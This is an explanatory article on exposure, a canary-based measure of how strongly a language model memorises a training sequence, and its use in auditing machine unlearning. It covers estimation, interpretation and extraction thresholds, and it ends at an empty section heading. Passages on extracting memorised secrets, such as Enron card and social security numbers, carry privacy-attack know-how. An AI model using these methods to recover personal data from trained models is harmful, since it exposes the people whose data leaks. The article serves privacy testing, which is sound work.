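# Exposure as a measure of memorisation, and its use in testing whether a model has forgotten a training sequence

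## Memorised sequences, planted canaries and the aim of unlearning

Exposure measures how much a trained language model helps someone guess a secret sequence, such as a card number, from its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) as a test that developers could run on a model trained on private text. Researchers have since also used it to check whether a procedure meant to make a model forget a sequence has worked.

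### How a language model scores a sequence

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a character, a word or a piece of a word. Almost all language models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text.

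The probability of a whole sequence is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Such products shrink very fast, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Carlini and colleagues define the log-perplexity of a sequence as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each token simply adds its own share, in bits. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

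| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/32 | 5 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 |
| whole sequence | 1/1,024 | 10 |

A lower log-perplexity means the sequence is more likely, and each bit less doubles its probability. Log-perplexity is also roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store the sequence using the model's probabilities, which is about 10 for "the cat sat". Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use it as a code length in this sense in *How much do language models memorize?*

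Log-perplexity here is a total over the sequence, so a long sequence will usually have a higher log-perplexity than a short one. Much of the literature instead computes "perplexity" from an average per token. The usual training loss for text, the error score that training is meant to lower, is log-perplexity apart from scaling, so training on a sentence directly lowers that sentence's log-perplexity.

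### Unintended memorisation

Any useful model must retain something from its training text, such as spelling, grammar and common turns of phrase. Carlini and colleagues call memorisation unintended when the model retains information that is irrelevant to the task and could not improve its accuracy. One person's social security number in a collection of financial news is a clear example, because it does not help the model predict any other sentence.

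Their motivating experiment added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the Penn Treebank, a standard dataset of about 5 MB of financial news. They trained a small model on this text to predict one character at a time. The model was a two-layer LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text in order, with about 600,000 parameters. They then entered the opening of the planted sentence and repeatedly took likely next characters. Whenever they supplied the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest of the nine-digit number.

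The person asking already knew the exact wording and a few of the digits, and a companion experiment shows how much that matters. Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, planted "the random number is 281265017" in the same dataset. The model did not produce the number when given only the opening words, but it did when "2812" was added. Yet when Carlini scored every possible nine-digit ending as a whole, the planted one was the most likely. Checking only what the model produced from the opening words would have missed a sequence that it had memorised about as thoroughly as it could.

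Carlini and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the planted number only because it had room to store the whole dataset. Its 600,000 parameters take up 2.4 MB at 32 bits each, and the dataset compresses to 1.7 MB. They rounded every weight to one of 256 values, which cut the storage to about 0.6 MB, and the planted number was still the most likely of all the candidates.

The memorisation did not depend on overtraining, in which the loss on held-out text starts to rise while the loss on the training text keeps falling. In the social security experiment, the researchers stopped training when the held-out loss was at its minimum. They also trained a model on only 5% of the dataset so that it would overtrain quickly. Memorisation of the planted number rose steeply for the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), peaked when the held-out loss was lowest,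 and grew no further as the model overtrained. Stopping at the minimum held-out loss, as is usual, therefore does not prevent memorisation. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overtraining, did not prevent extraction either.

Carlini distinguishes overfitting, which concerns a model and its whole dataset, from unintended memorisation, which concerns one particular example. A model can therefore do well on every average measure and still assign one person's number a higher probability than other numbers.

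These were tiny models by present standards, but researchers still plant text to study memorisation in much larger ones. The core experiment of *Hubble* (2025) used eight models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Four of the models had planted text in their training data, and the other four did not.

### Why the test compares a planted sequence with its equivalents

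A sequence can get a low log-perplexity because the model trained on it or because it resembles a lot of other text, so the log-perplexity of a secret is not enough to show that the model memorised it. Carlini and colleagues give the example that any decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" likelier than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase appeared in its training data. Similarly, Morris and colleagues note that a model may give the right answer to a sum that was never in its training data.

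A tester needs a sequence for which the second cause is absent, or at least equally present in everything it is compared with. A canary meets this need. It is a random sequence that the tester plants in the training data to measure how strongly the model memorises it. It has a fixed part, called the format, such as "The random number is", and a random part, which the tester draws from a known set of possible values called the randomness space.

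Suppose the canary contains a nine-digit number, and the model has learned from its training only that nine digits follow the opening words, so it treats all digits as equally likely. Each digit then adds log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, to the score, and each of the billion possible numbers adds about 29.9 bits. The opening words add the same number of bits for every candidate, so they don't affect the comparison. Real models favour some digits over others, but a tester who draws the number at random does so independently of those preferences. If the planted number still scores far below nearly all the others, either it was in the training data or the low score is due to luck, and the probability of that much luck is easy to calculate. Exposure expresses the comparison as a single figure in bits, based on the canary's rank among all the values it could have taken.

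### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The best-known reason to remove a sequence from a model is legal. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), adds other reasons, such as removing poisoned, mislabelled or outdated data. In all these cases, deleting the stored file is not enough, because the model's weights stay the same. Regulators have also considered whether a model trained on personal data still counts as holding any. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board when an AI model can be considered anonymous, and the board issued an opinion in response (EDPB, 2024).

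Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Those examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the changed model with the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

The order of the training examples varies randomly from run to run, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define successful unlearning over many possible runs. Training on an example and then unlearning it should produce the same distribution of models as never training on it.

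Retraining meets this definition by construction, but it takes a lot of computation. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe it as often impractical. Bourtoule and colleagues sped it up by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and retraining only the model whose part had contained the deleted example. On a simple dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On the much harder ImageNet image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast and reduced accuracy by about 19 percentage points, although starting from an already trained network made this drop much smaller.

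Most methods therefore leave the trained model in place and alter its weights. Gradient ascent is the simplest of them. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction, so that the loss on the forget set rises. Many versions add a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low, as in the formula that *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives:

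minimise: −(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set)

where λ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The same work describes this as effectively reversing the original updates, but that is only loosely true, because gradient ascent starts from the finished weights and does not retrace the path that led to them. Every training step after the first one to include a secret depends on that step, which Bourtoule and colleagues give as one reason unlearning is hard. The first term of the formula also has no natural stopping point. The loss on a sequence is its log-perplexity apart from scaling, so gradient ascent raises the number that a memorisation test relies on, and can raise it above the value a retrained model would give.

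### Why removal needs a measurement

A mathematical guarantee would make testing less urgent, and such guarantees are usually modelled on differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private, with parameter epsilon, if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^epsilon, apart from a small allowance. This limits each example's influence but does not eliminate it, so differential privacy is not a substitute for unlearning.

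Certified unlearning applies the same kind of inequality to a different pair, the unlearned model and one produced without the forget set. Gradient ascent has no certificate of this kind. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), most earlier certificates rely on assumptions that neural networks violate, often that the loss is convex, or roughly shaped like a single bowl. The paper's own method, which does cover neural networks, continues training on the retain set while limiting the size of the updates or of the weights and adding random noise.

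Inspecting the weights also does not settle whether a model was trained on the deleted example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a dataset without that example can lead to the same weights as the original data.

The remaining evidence comes from the model's behaviour, much of it through membership inference, the attempt to decide whether a given example was in the training data. A typical attack computes the model's loss on the example, or compares the example's likelihood under the model and under a reference model, and classifies the example as training data if the result passes a threshold.

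Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used such attacks to compute lower bounds on epsilon for unlearning methods, on a set of images and on Shakespeare's text. The bounds were very small for certified methods but frequently exceeded 50 to 60 for uncertified ones, including gradient ascent on the forget set. At an epsilon of 50, the permitted factor is about 5 × 10^21, which amounts to no guarantee.

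*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven unlearning methods on language models against four criteria: forgetting, retained ability, resistance to membership inference, and whether the provider could produce evidence of the deletion. None passed all four. Plain gradient ascent passed the membership test only in part and failed the other three, including forgetting.

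The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues tests an algorithm over many rounds of training and unlearning. A provider who has just run gradient ascent on one model wants to know something narrower, whether that model still favours a particular sequence over others that could equally well have taken its place. If the sequence is a canary, the tester can measure this numerically, because they know every value the random part could have taken and can score them all before and after the procedure.

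## How exposure is defined and estimated

Before defining exposure, Carlini and colleagues tried a simpler comparison. They planted a random number once in the Penn Treebank, trained their small model for one epoch, and compared the planted number's log-perplexity with that of one other random number. The planted number had the lower log-perplexity in 88 of 100 repetitions, compared with about 50 expected by chance. This is good evidence of memorisation, but a comparison with one other number does not show whether the planted number would also score lower than a thousand others, or a billion.

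### From rank to exposure

A canary's rank is the number of possible values in the randomness space whose log-perplexity, in the same format, is no higher than the canary's. The count includes the canary, so the most likely value has rank 1. Below, N is the size of the randomness space and r is the canary's rank.

Rank can be read as an amount of work. Suppose someone knows the format and wants to guess the random part. Carlini and colleagues use the guessing entropy, which is the number of guesses that the best strategy needs on average. Without the model, all N values are equally likely, so the guesser can only try them in some arbitrary order and will on average find the right one about halfway through, after N/2 guesses. With the model, the guesser can try the values from most to least likely, and reaches the canary at guess number r. The model has therefore cut the work by a factor of

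(N/2) / r

Because this factor can be anything from below one to hundreds of millions, it is easier to handle as a logarithm:

log2 N − log2 r − 1

The −1 comes from the half in N/2. Carlini and colleagues drop it to simplify later formulas, which leaves the definition:

**exposure = log2 N − log2 r**

Dropping the constant adds one bit to every exposure value, so comparisons between canaries do not change. A canary in the exact middle of the ranking therefore has an exposure of 1 rather than 0, even though using the model does not reduce the expected number of guesses.

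The derivation compares the average number of guesses needed without the model to the canary's rank. Because that rank is a single outcome, a canary that the model never saw can get a high exposure by luck, though this is rare.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that guessing in order of likelihood may not be the best strategy. *Truth Serum* (2022) used secrets of six digits, and ranking candidates by the model's own loss gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits, less than one decimal digit's worth. The loss on the planted number did fall during training, but many other numbers, such as 000000 and 123456, were much more likely to begin with. Adding the scores of other models, trained on similar text without the canaries, to the ranking raised the average to 7.4 bits. Carlini therefore describes exposure as a lower bound on how much a model has memorised.

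### A worked example

In "The random number is 281265017", the random part has nine digits, so N is a billion and log2 N is 29.9. The planted number ranked first among them, so its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits. Other ranks in the same space would give:

| Rank of the canary | Share of values at least as likely | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | 29.9 |
| 2 | two in a billion | 28.9 |
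| 1,000 | one in a million | 19.9 |
| 500 million | half | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | all | 0 |

Each halving of the rank adds one bit to a canary's exposure. A canary ranked 1,000th out of a billion candidates is still ahead of 99.9999% of them, but its exposure is about ten bits below the maximum.

Exposure depends only on how the candidates rank, not on how far apart their log-perplexities are. The planted number had a log-perplexity of 14.63 and the runner-up, 281265117, had 18.56, which makes the planted number about 15 times as likely. If the gap had been a hundredth of a bit, the exposure would still have been 29.9. A rank of 1 also does not guarantee that the model will produce the secret when given only the opening words. Here the most likely first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) likewise describes exposure as a rank-based measure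 and not a probability of recovery, and measures recovery separately.

The highest possible exposure, the ceiling, is log2 N, so it depends on how many values the tester allows:

| Values the random part could take | Number of values | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The true value and 63 alternatives | 64 | 6.0 |
| Six digits | 1 million | 19.9 |
| Nine digits | 1 billion | 29.9 |
| Sixteen digits, as in a card number | 10^16 | 53.2 |
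| Eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735 | about 2.6 × 10^43 | 144.2 |

An exposure of 6 bits means complete memorisation in the first row, but among nine-digit numbers it corresponds to a rank of about 15.6 million. Carlini and colleagues chose not to rescale exposure to a common range, because revealing one secret out of a vast number of possibilities can do more harm than revealing one out of a few dozen, which anyone could try in turn. As a result, an exposure value means little without the size of the candidate set.

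### Exposure as a probability

Scoring every candidate soon takes too much computation. For the small Penn Treebank model, Carlini puts the time to score all nine-digit numbers at a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Carlini and colleagues estimate that scoring all sixteen-digit numbers would take 4,100 GPU-years. A second form of the definition makes it possible to estimate exposure without scoring every candidate.

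Combining the two logarithms gives

exposure = log2 N − log2 r = −log2(r/N)

Now pick one value at random from the randomness space, with all N equally likely. By the definition of rank, exactly r of them are at least as likely under the model as the canary. The probability of picking one of those is r/N. Hence

**exposure = −log2(probability that a random value is at least as likely as the canary)**

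This identity is exact. It replaces a position in a very long list with a share of that list, which can be estimated from a sample. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the two methods that Carlini and colleagues built on this identity, sampling and distribution modelling, as the ways to compute exposure over a large set.

### Estimating exposure from a sample

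To estimate exposure by sampling, the tester draws some reference sequences in the same way as the canary, keeps them out of training, scores them all, and finds the canary's rank among them. The number of references takes the place of N. With 1,000 references:

| Rank against 1,000 references | Estimated exposure | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | none can be given, since the true value may be far higher |
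| 10 | 6.64 | about half a bit |
| 500 | 1.00 | about 0.05 bits |

The estimate is accurate when hundreds of references score below the canary, but it gets worse towards the top of the ranking, where it depends on very few references. At rank 10, only nine references score below the canary, and another sample could easily have produced six or twelve.

An exposure estimate based on 1,000 random references cannot exceed 9.97 bits. Suppose a nine-digit canary has a true rank of 100,000 out of a billion, which gives it a true exposure of 13.3 bits. Each random reference has a one in 10,000 chance of being at least as likely as the canary, so about 90% of samples of 1,000 will contain no such reference, and the estimate will be 9.97. A canary with a true rank of 1 gets the same estimate. A tester who finds rank 1 among 1,000 references can conclude with 95% confidence that the true exposure is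 at least about 8.4 bits, but cannot set an upper limit from the sample.

Adding references raises the maximum exposure that can be estimated only slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million references, and reaching 29.9 takes a billion, which for a nine-digit canary means scoring every possible sequence.

### Estimating exposure from a fitted curve

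Carlini and colleagues use extrapolation to estimate the exposure of canaries that have a lower log-perplexity than every reference in the sample. The tester scores a sample of references as before, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of their log-perplexities, and takes the area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity. That area estimates the share of values at least as likely as the canary, and the estimated exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

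"The Secret Sharer" uses a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can stretch further on one side than the other. Its three parameters set the centre, width and skew. The paper plots this curve over the log-perplexities of all one billion nine-digit numbers and describes the match as almost perfect.

For example, suppose the references have a mean log-perplexity of 40 bits and a standard deviation of 4, with no skew. A canary that scores 16 bits is six standard deviations below the mean. The area under a normal curve beyond that point is about one in a billion, so the estimated exposure is 29.9. A canary that scores 12 bits is seven standard deviations below the mean, and its estimated exposure is 39.5.

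If these are nine-digit numbers, the second estimate is almost ten bits above the ceiling. This can happen because the area under the curve does not count the canary itself and so shrinks towards zero as the canary's score falls, while the true share includes the canary and can never fall below one in a billion. Estimates above the ceiling are common in the experiments of Carlini and colleagues. In a comparison of network designs, they report exposures of 35 to 38 for four recurrent networks (the LSTM and a close relative) trained with a nine-digit canary. If the curve were right, an estimate of 38 would mean that the expected number of candidates scoring as low as the canary, out of a billion, was only about 0.004.

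Carlini and colleagues regard the estimate's lack of an upper limit as useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin. When they overtrained a model on 5% of the dataset, the estimated exposure was significantly higher at epoch 10 than at epoch 40, although the canary ranked first at every epoch after the tenth. The true exposure had stayed the same, but the canary's margin over the other numbers, relative to their spread, had changed.

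### How far to trust the extrapolation

Carlini and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a sample and that of a proposed curve. The test did not reject the skew-normal on a million samples (p above 0.1), but it did on a billion (p below 0.01), according to an earlier version of the paper. The skew-normal is therefore a very good approximation but not the exact distribution.

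The test is a poor check on the far tail, however, where high exposures come from. With a million samples, a p-value above 0.1 means that the largest gap is smaller than about 0.0012, a share that corresponds to an exposure of just under 10 bits. For a canary at 30 bits, the share is one in a billion, and the curve could be wrong about it by a factor of thousands and still pass the test. The p-value may also be too high, because a curve adjusted to a sample will lie closer to it than the true distribution would. According to Wolfram Research's *KolmogorovSmirnovTest* (2010), a page of software documentation, the test is not valid for some distributions when their parameters come from the same data.

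Small errors in the fit also grow in the tail. In the invented example above, with the canary at 16 bits and the mean at 40, slightly different curves give these estimates:

| Fitted curve | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation 4, no skew | 29.9 |
| Standard deviation 4.2, no skew | 27.4 |
| Standard deviation 3.8, no skew | 32.8 |
| Standard deviation 4, skewness −0.1 (longer tail towards low scores) | 25.8 |
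| Standard deviation 4, skewness +0.1 (longer tail towards high scores) | 33.5 |

A skewness of 0.1 is hardly visible in a plot. With 1,000 references, the sampling error in skewness is about 0.08, so a tester could easily get any of these curves from the same model. A fit to 1,000 references can be off by several bits at this distance even when the skew-normal is the right family. A larger sample reduces this error, but not the error from choosing the wrong family.

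Memorisation may also distort the tail of the distribution. Carlini and colleagues list the 20 most likely numbers in their experiment, and the 19 after the canary are all slight variants of it, mostly with a digit or two changed. Training on the canary had also made its near copies more likely. Only 81 of the billion numbers differ from the canary in exactly one digit, so a random sample will almost never include one, and a curve fitted to the sample does not account for them.

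There is some direct evidence that the method works despite this. In the earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues trained a range of models, estimated the canary's exposure in each from a fitted curve, and used a search algorithm to count how many numbers were actually at least as likely as the canary. In a space of a billion, an estimate of 30 or more should mean rank 1, and it did most of the time. This supports using the estimate to judge whether a canary ranks near the top, at least for small character-level models and digits, but not reading much into the difference between estimates of 33 and 35.

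Statisticians meet the same problem in permutation tests, where they compare an observed result with results from randomly shuffled data and often find that the observed result is more extreme than all of them. In *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016) compared several remedies, including fitting one curve to the whole distribution and fitting a curve only to its extreme tail. They recommend the tail fit for most settings. It is attractive for exposure because the shape of the middle of the distribution no longer determines the shape of the fitted tail.

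The tail fit can also fail, because the usual tail curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, sometimes has an end point beyond which its area is exactly zero. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) point out in *permApprox* that an observed result beyond that point gets a probability of zero, which for a canary would mean infinite exposure. They force the end point to lie beyond the observed value during fitting. This removes the zeros, but the estimate is still an extrapolation.

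### Two ways of counting the rank

When a tester scores the whole randomness space, the canary is one of the N candidates, so its rank is between 1 and N. When the tester scores only a sample, there are two conventions for ranking the canary, and both appear in papers.

*TRAP* (2026) applies exposure to real private details in a text, comparing each with up to 63 other values of the same type. It counts the true value among the candidates, and the true value's rank is one plus the number of alternatives that score at least as well. With 63 alternatives, the rank runs from 1 to 64 and exposure from 6 bits down to 0.

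*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) excludes the canary from the set of references. With n references, the canary's rank ranges from 1, if it comes before all of them, to n + 1, if it comes after all of them. Exposure is log2 n minus log2 of the rank, so its highest value is log2 n and its lowest is slightly negative.

| | Canary counted among the candidates | Canary compared with n separate references |
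|---|---|---|
| Formula | log2(n + 1) − log2 rank | log2 n − log2 rank |
| Range with n = 63 | 0 to 6.00 | −0.02 to 5.98 |
| Range with n = 1,000 | 0 to 9.967 | −0.001 to 9.966 |

Apart from ties, the rank is the same in both columns, and the results differ only by the constant log2((n + 1)/n), which is negligible with 1,000 references. A small negative exposure in a published table is therefore not a sign of an error or of negative memorisation.

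Leaving the canary out of the count is a mistake because it can make the estimated exposure infinite. The sampling formula of Carlini and colleagues takes the share of a random subset that is at least as likely as the canary. A small random subset will usually not contain the canary, so if the canary is more likely than every sequence in it, the share is zero and the exposure is infinite. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found the same fault in much genetics software. They show that when b of m random results are at least as extreme as the observed one, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), not b/m. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that the corrected formula becomes a plain share once the original observation is added to the sample. Counting the canary among the candidates makes the same correction.

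If the canary is counted along with the references, 2 to the power of minus the sampled exposure is the p-value for the hypothesis that the canary is no different from the references. For example, an exposure of 9.97 from 1,000 references corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. An unmemorised canary will reach that exposure about once in a thousand tries, so a tester who plants hundreds of canaries should expect an occasional high value by chance.

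The ranking also needs a rule for ties. Carlini et al. and *TRAP* count a tie against the canary, while Jagielski counts only the references with a strictly lower loss. Ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but coarse rounding produces them, and so would a damaged model that gave every candidate the same score. With such a model, the canary would rank last under the first rule, with an exposure of 0, and first under Jagielski's, with the maximum exposure. A tester should therefore count the ties and examine the scores if there are more than a few.

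### A procedure, and which estimate to use

The following pseudocode computes both estimates and counts the canary among the candidates:

```
score(text) = sum over tokens of -log2 P(token | earlier tokens)

exposure(format, secret, n):
    c    = score(format + secret)
    refs = n random values from the randomness space,
           leaving out every value planted in training
    s    = [score(format + v) for v in refs]

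    rank    = 1 + (number of values in s that are <= c)
    sampled = log2(n + 1) - log2(rank)

    curve  = fit a skew-normal to s      # not to c
    fitted = -log2(area under curve to the left of c)

    return rank, sampled, fitted
```

The fit leaves out the canary's own score because including a strongly memorised canary would extend the fitted tail towards that score and lower the canary's estimated exposure. However, Peschel and colleagues report, citing Winkler and colleagues, that leaving out the observed value can make the estimated probabilities too small, while including it tends to make them too cautious. The size of the effect depends on the number of samples, which is another reason to use many references. The area should come from a routine that stays accurate for very small probabilities, since rounding error can otherwise exceed an area of one in a trillion.

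If the randomness space is small enough, it is best to score every candidate instead of using either estimate, because the result is exact except for ties. The experiments in *Truth Serum* used only six digits so that all one million candidates could be scored.

For a larger space, sampling is the better choice whenever the canary falls well inside the range of the references, say at rank 10 or worse. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and its error is easy to calculate. It suits the usual check after unlearning, which is whether exposure has returned to about 1, because at that level a sample of 1,000 references has a typical error of only about 0.05 bits. The fitted curve should give nearly the same answer in this range. If it doesn't, the curve is wrong and its estimates in the tail are unreliable.

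The fitted curve is worth using only when the canary ranks above all or nearly all the references and the tester needs to know by how much, for instance to see whether a procedure has weakened the memorisation of a canary that still ranks first. The tester should then report the sampled result as a lower limit ("at least 9.97 bits, from 1,000 references"), with the fitted figure beside it, labelled as an extrapolation. If the fitted estimate for a nine-digit canary is 36, the report should state that this estimate exceeds the ceiling of 29.9, and the tester should not average it with sampled or exact values from other canaries.

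## How to read an exposure value

### Chance level

Suppose a tester draws a canary at random but never adds it to the training data. Because the draw is independent of the model's preferences, every rank from 1 to N is equally likely. To have an exposure of at least t, the canary must rank among the first N × 2^−t values, so

P(exposure ≥ t) ≈ 2^−t

| Exposure | Share of unseen canaries that reach it |
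|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The first two rows give the median, 1, and the 75th percentile, 2. The mean is the area under the curve 2^−t from zero to infinity, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Jagielski proposes these three figures as baselines for canary experiments. The mean is higher than the median because a canary can score far above 1 by chance but can't score below 0. Jagielski prefers the median, which is less sensitive to outliers.

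The standard deviation of exposure for unseen canaries is also about 1.44, so the mean or median exposure of m independent unseen canaries has a typical error of about 1.44/√m. This is 0.46 for ten canaries and 0.18 for 64.

Random guessing gives a mean exposure of about 1.44 but a median of 1, so it is easy to compare a result with the wrong baseline. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* reports exposures of around 1.44 for models trained with an epsilon of 0.1 and describes them as close to random guessing, which is correct for a mean. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports a median of 1.39 for 72 canaries that each appeared 128 times, in a set-up where the model could copy the secret from its input. With 72 canaries the standard error is 0.17, so 1.39 is about two standard errors above the chance median. Any memorisation was slight, but the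 result does not rule it out.

A low value for a single canary is weak evidence for or against memorisation. Carlini and colleagues added one canary to the Penn Treebank and trained seven models with differentially private methods. The estimated exposures ranged from 1.1 to 3.6. An unseen canary reaches 3.6 about 8% of the time, so none of the seven values is convincing evidence of memorisation on its own. All seven are above 1, and seven independent unseen canaries would all exceed 1 only once in 128 times. But the models seem to have shared one canary. If its digits happened to be likely under these models even without training on it, it would have ranked fairly high in all of them, so seven different canaries would have been more informative.

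### Exposure as a p-value

Exposure is minus log2 of a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. The shares in the table above are therefore p-values.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) gives a short proof that this holds for any model. At most k of the N values can have a rank of k or better, so a random draw picks one of them with probability at most k/N. The proof assumes nothing about the model's size, design or training, but it requires that the tester drew the canary uniformly from the candidates and that nothing else in the training data depends on which one was drawn.

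The paper illustrates the second condition by supposing that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on web text that excluded the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training text would include reviews and fan pages. The name's high exposure would therefore not show that the model had been trained on the books. A string of random characters that nobody quotes avoids this problem.

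The p-value is not the probability that the model failed to memorise the canary, because that probability also depends on how plausible memorisation was to begin with. A tester who picks the highest exposure from a batch needs a stricter threshold, since the highest exposure among 64 unseen canaries will be 6 or more about 63% of the time. For a canary picked this way from a batch of m to be significant at the usual 5% level, its exposure should be at least log2 m + 4.3, which is 10.3 for a batch of 64.

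Exposure depends only on a canary's rank among the candidates, so a value of 3 means that one in eight of the candidates is at least as likely as the canary. Exposure is sometimes misread as a ratio of probabilities. Carlini and colleagues themselves describe a canary with an exposure of 3 as eight times as likely to occur as another random sequence.

Exposure can detect memorisation of a canary that is still far too hard to recover. In their largest test, the researchers planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. That is good evidence of some memorisation, since p is about 0.001. But if the canary had three free words from a vocabulary of at least 10,000, roughly a billion or more combinations were still at least as likely as the canary,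 and the researchers' search methods did not come close to finding it.

### What an exposure of 0 means

An exposure of 0 means that the canary ranks last, with the model assigning it a lower probability than every alternative. It does not mean that the model has no memory of the canary. An unseen canary typically has an exposure of about 1, and the probability that its exposure is exactly 0 is only 1/N.

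Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) make this mistake in *Secrets Everywhere*, a study of models that predict where people will go next, when they state that an exposure of 0 means no memorisation. One source of confusion may be that some related measures are zero at chance level. For example, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) defines a "generalized exposure" that is zero for random canaries when the model has memorised nothing. Exposure itself was also zero at chance level in the original derivation, before Carlini and colleagues dropped the −1 from the formula.

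The logarithm also makes unusually low ranks hard to notice. The entire bottom half of the ranking falls between 1 and 0:

| Position of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6.64 or more |
| Top 10% | 3.32 or more |
| Middle | 1 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.15 or less |
| Bottom 1% | 0.014 or less |

A canary in the bottom 1% is just as unusual as one in the top 1%, but its exposure is only one bit from the median instead of more than five. After unlearning, an exposure of 0.01 is a sign that the procedure has pushed the canary below where a model that never saw it would usually place it, even though the value may look like a complete success. When exposure is close to 0, the rank is easier to interpret.

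### When a secret can be extracted

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a high exposure means that someone could recover the secret. They trained many models on the Penn Treebank with a canary from a space of about 2^30 values. They varied how often the canary appeared and how they trained the models, but kept the final accuracy the same. They then tried to extract the canary from each model with a search that extends partial sequences one token at a time, starting with the most likely, to find the most likely complete sequence without scoring every candidate.

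Extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the ceiling of about 30 because they come from a fitted curve. The curve implies a similar threshold. At an estimate of 30, about one other candidate should score as well as the canary, so the canary may or may not rank first. At 33, the expected number of such candidates is about 0.12, so the canary should rank first nearly nine times in ten.

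The figures 31 and 33 apply only to spaces of about 2^30 values. In general, the search should succeed when the estimated exposure reaches or slightly exceeds the ceiling. For eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the ceiling is about 144.

A secret below the threshold may still be at risk. A canary's rank is 2^(ceiling − exposure), so with a ceiling of 30, an exposure of 20 puts the canary at about rank 1,000. The search would return a different number first, but someone who could check guesses, for instance by trying them as a password, would need at most about 1,000 tries. However, the search needs the model's probabilities and the text around the secret, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may have neither.

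They also tested secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron dataset contains several hundred thousand emails between the company's employees, which a US regulator released after investigating the firm. Some include social security or credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate character-level model on the emails of each user who had sent such a secret, and extracted three of the ten secrets. The implied ranks below follow from the estimated exposures if all nine or sixteen digits were free:

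| Secret | Estimated exposure | Ceiling | Implied rank | Extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 52 | 53.2 | 2 | yes |
| Card number | 48 | 53.2 | 36 | yes |
| Card number | 36 | 53.2 | 150,000 | no |
| Card number | 29 | 53.2 | 19 million | no |
| Social security number | 32 | 29.9 | 1 | yes |
| Social security number | 22 | 29.9 | 240 | no |
| Social security number | 16 | 29.9 | 15,000 | no |
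| Social security number (two cases) | 13 | 29.9 | 120,000 | no |
| Social security number | 10 | 29.9 | 980,000 | no |

The card number's exposure of 48 is puzzling because it implies that about 35 other numbers should have come before it. The fitted curve may have been off by a few bits, which can easily happen so far into the tail. There may also have been fewer than 10^16 real candidates. The last digit of a card number is a check digit determined by the others, so only about 10^15 numbers are valid, which lowers the ceiling to 49.8. In either case, an estimate a few bits below the nominal ceiling does not guarantee that a secret is safe.

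All ten secrets had exposures well above chance, which suggests that memorisation is not limited to planted text. The p-values are only approximate here because the secrets were not drawn uniformly at random for the test.

### Comparing values from different randomness spaces

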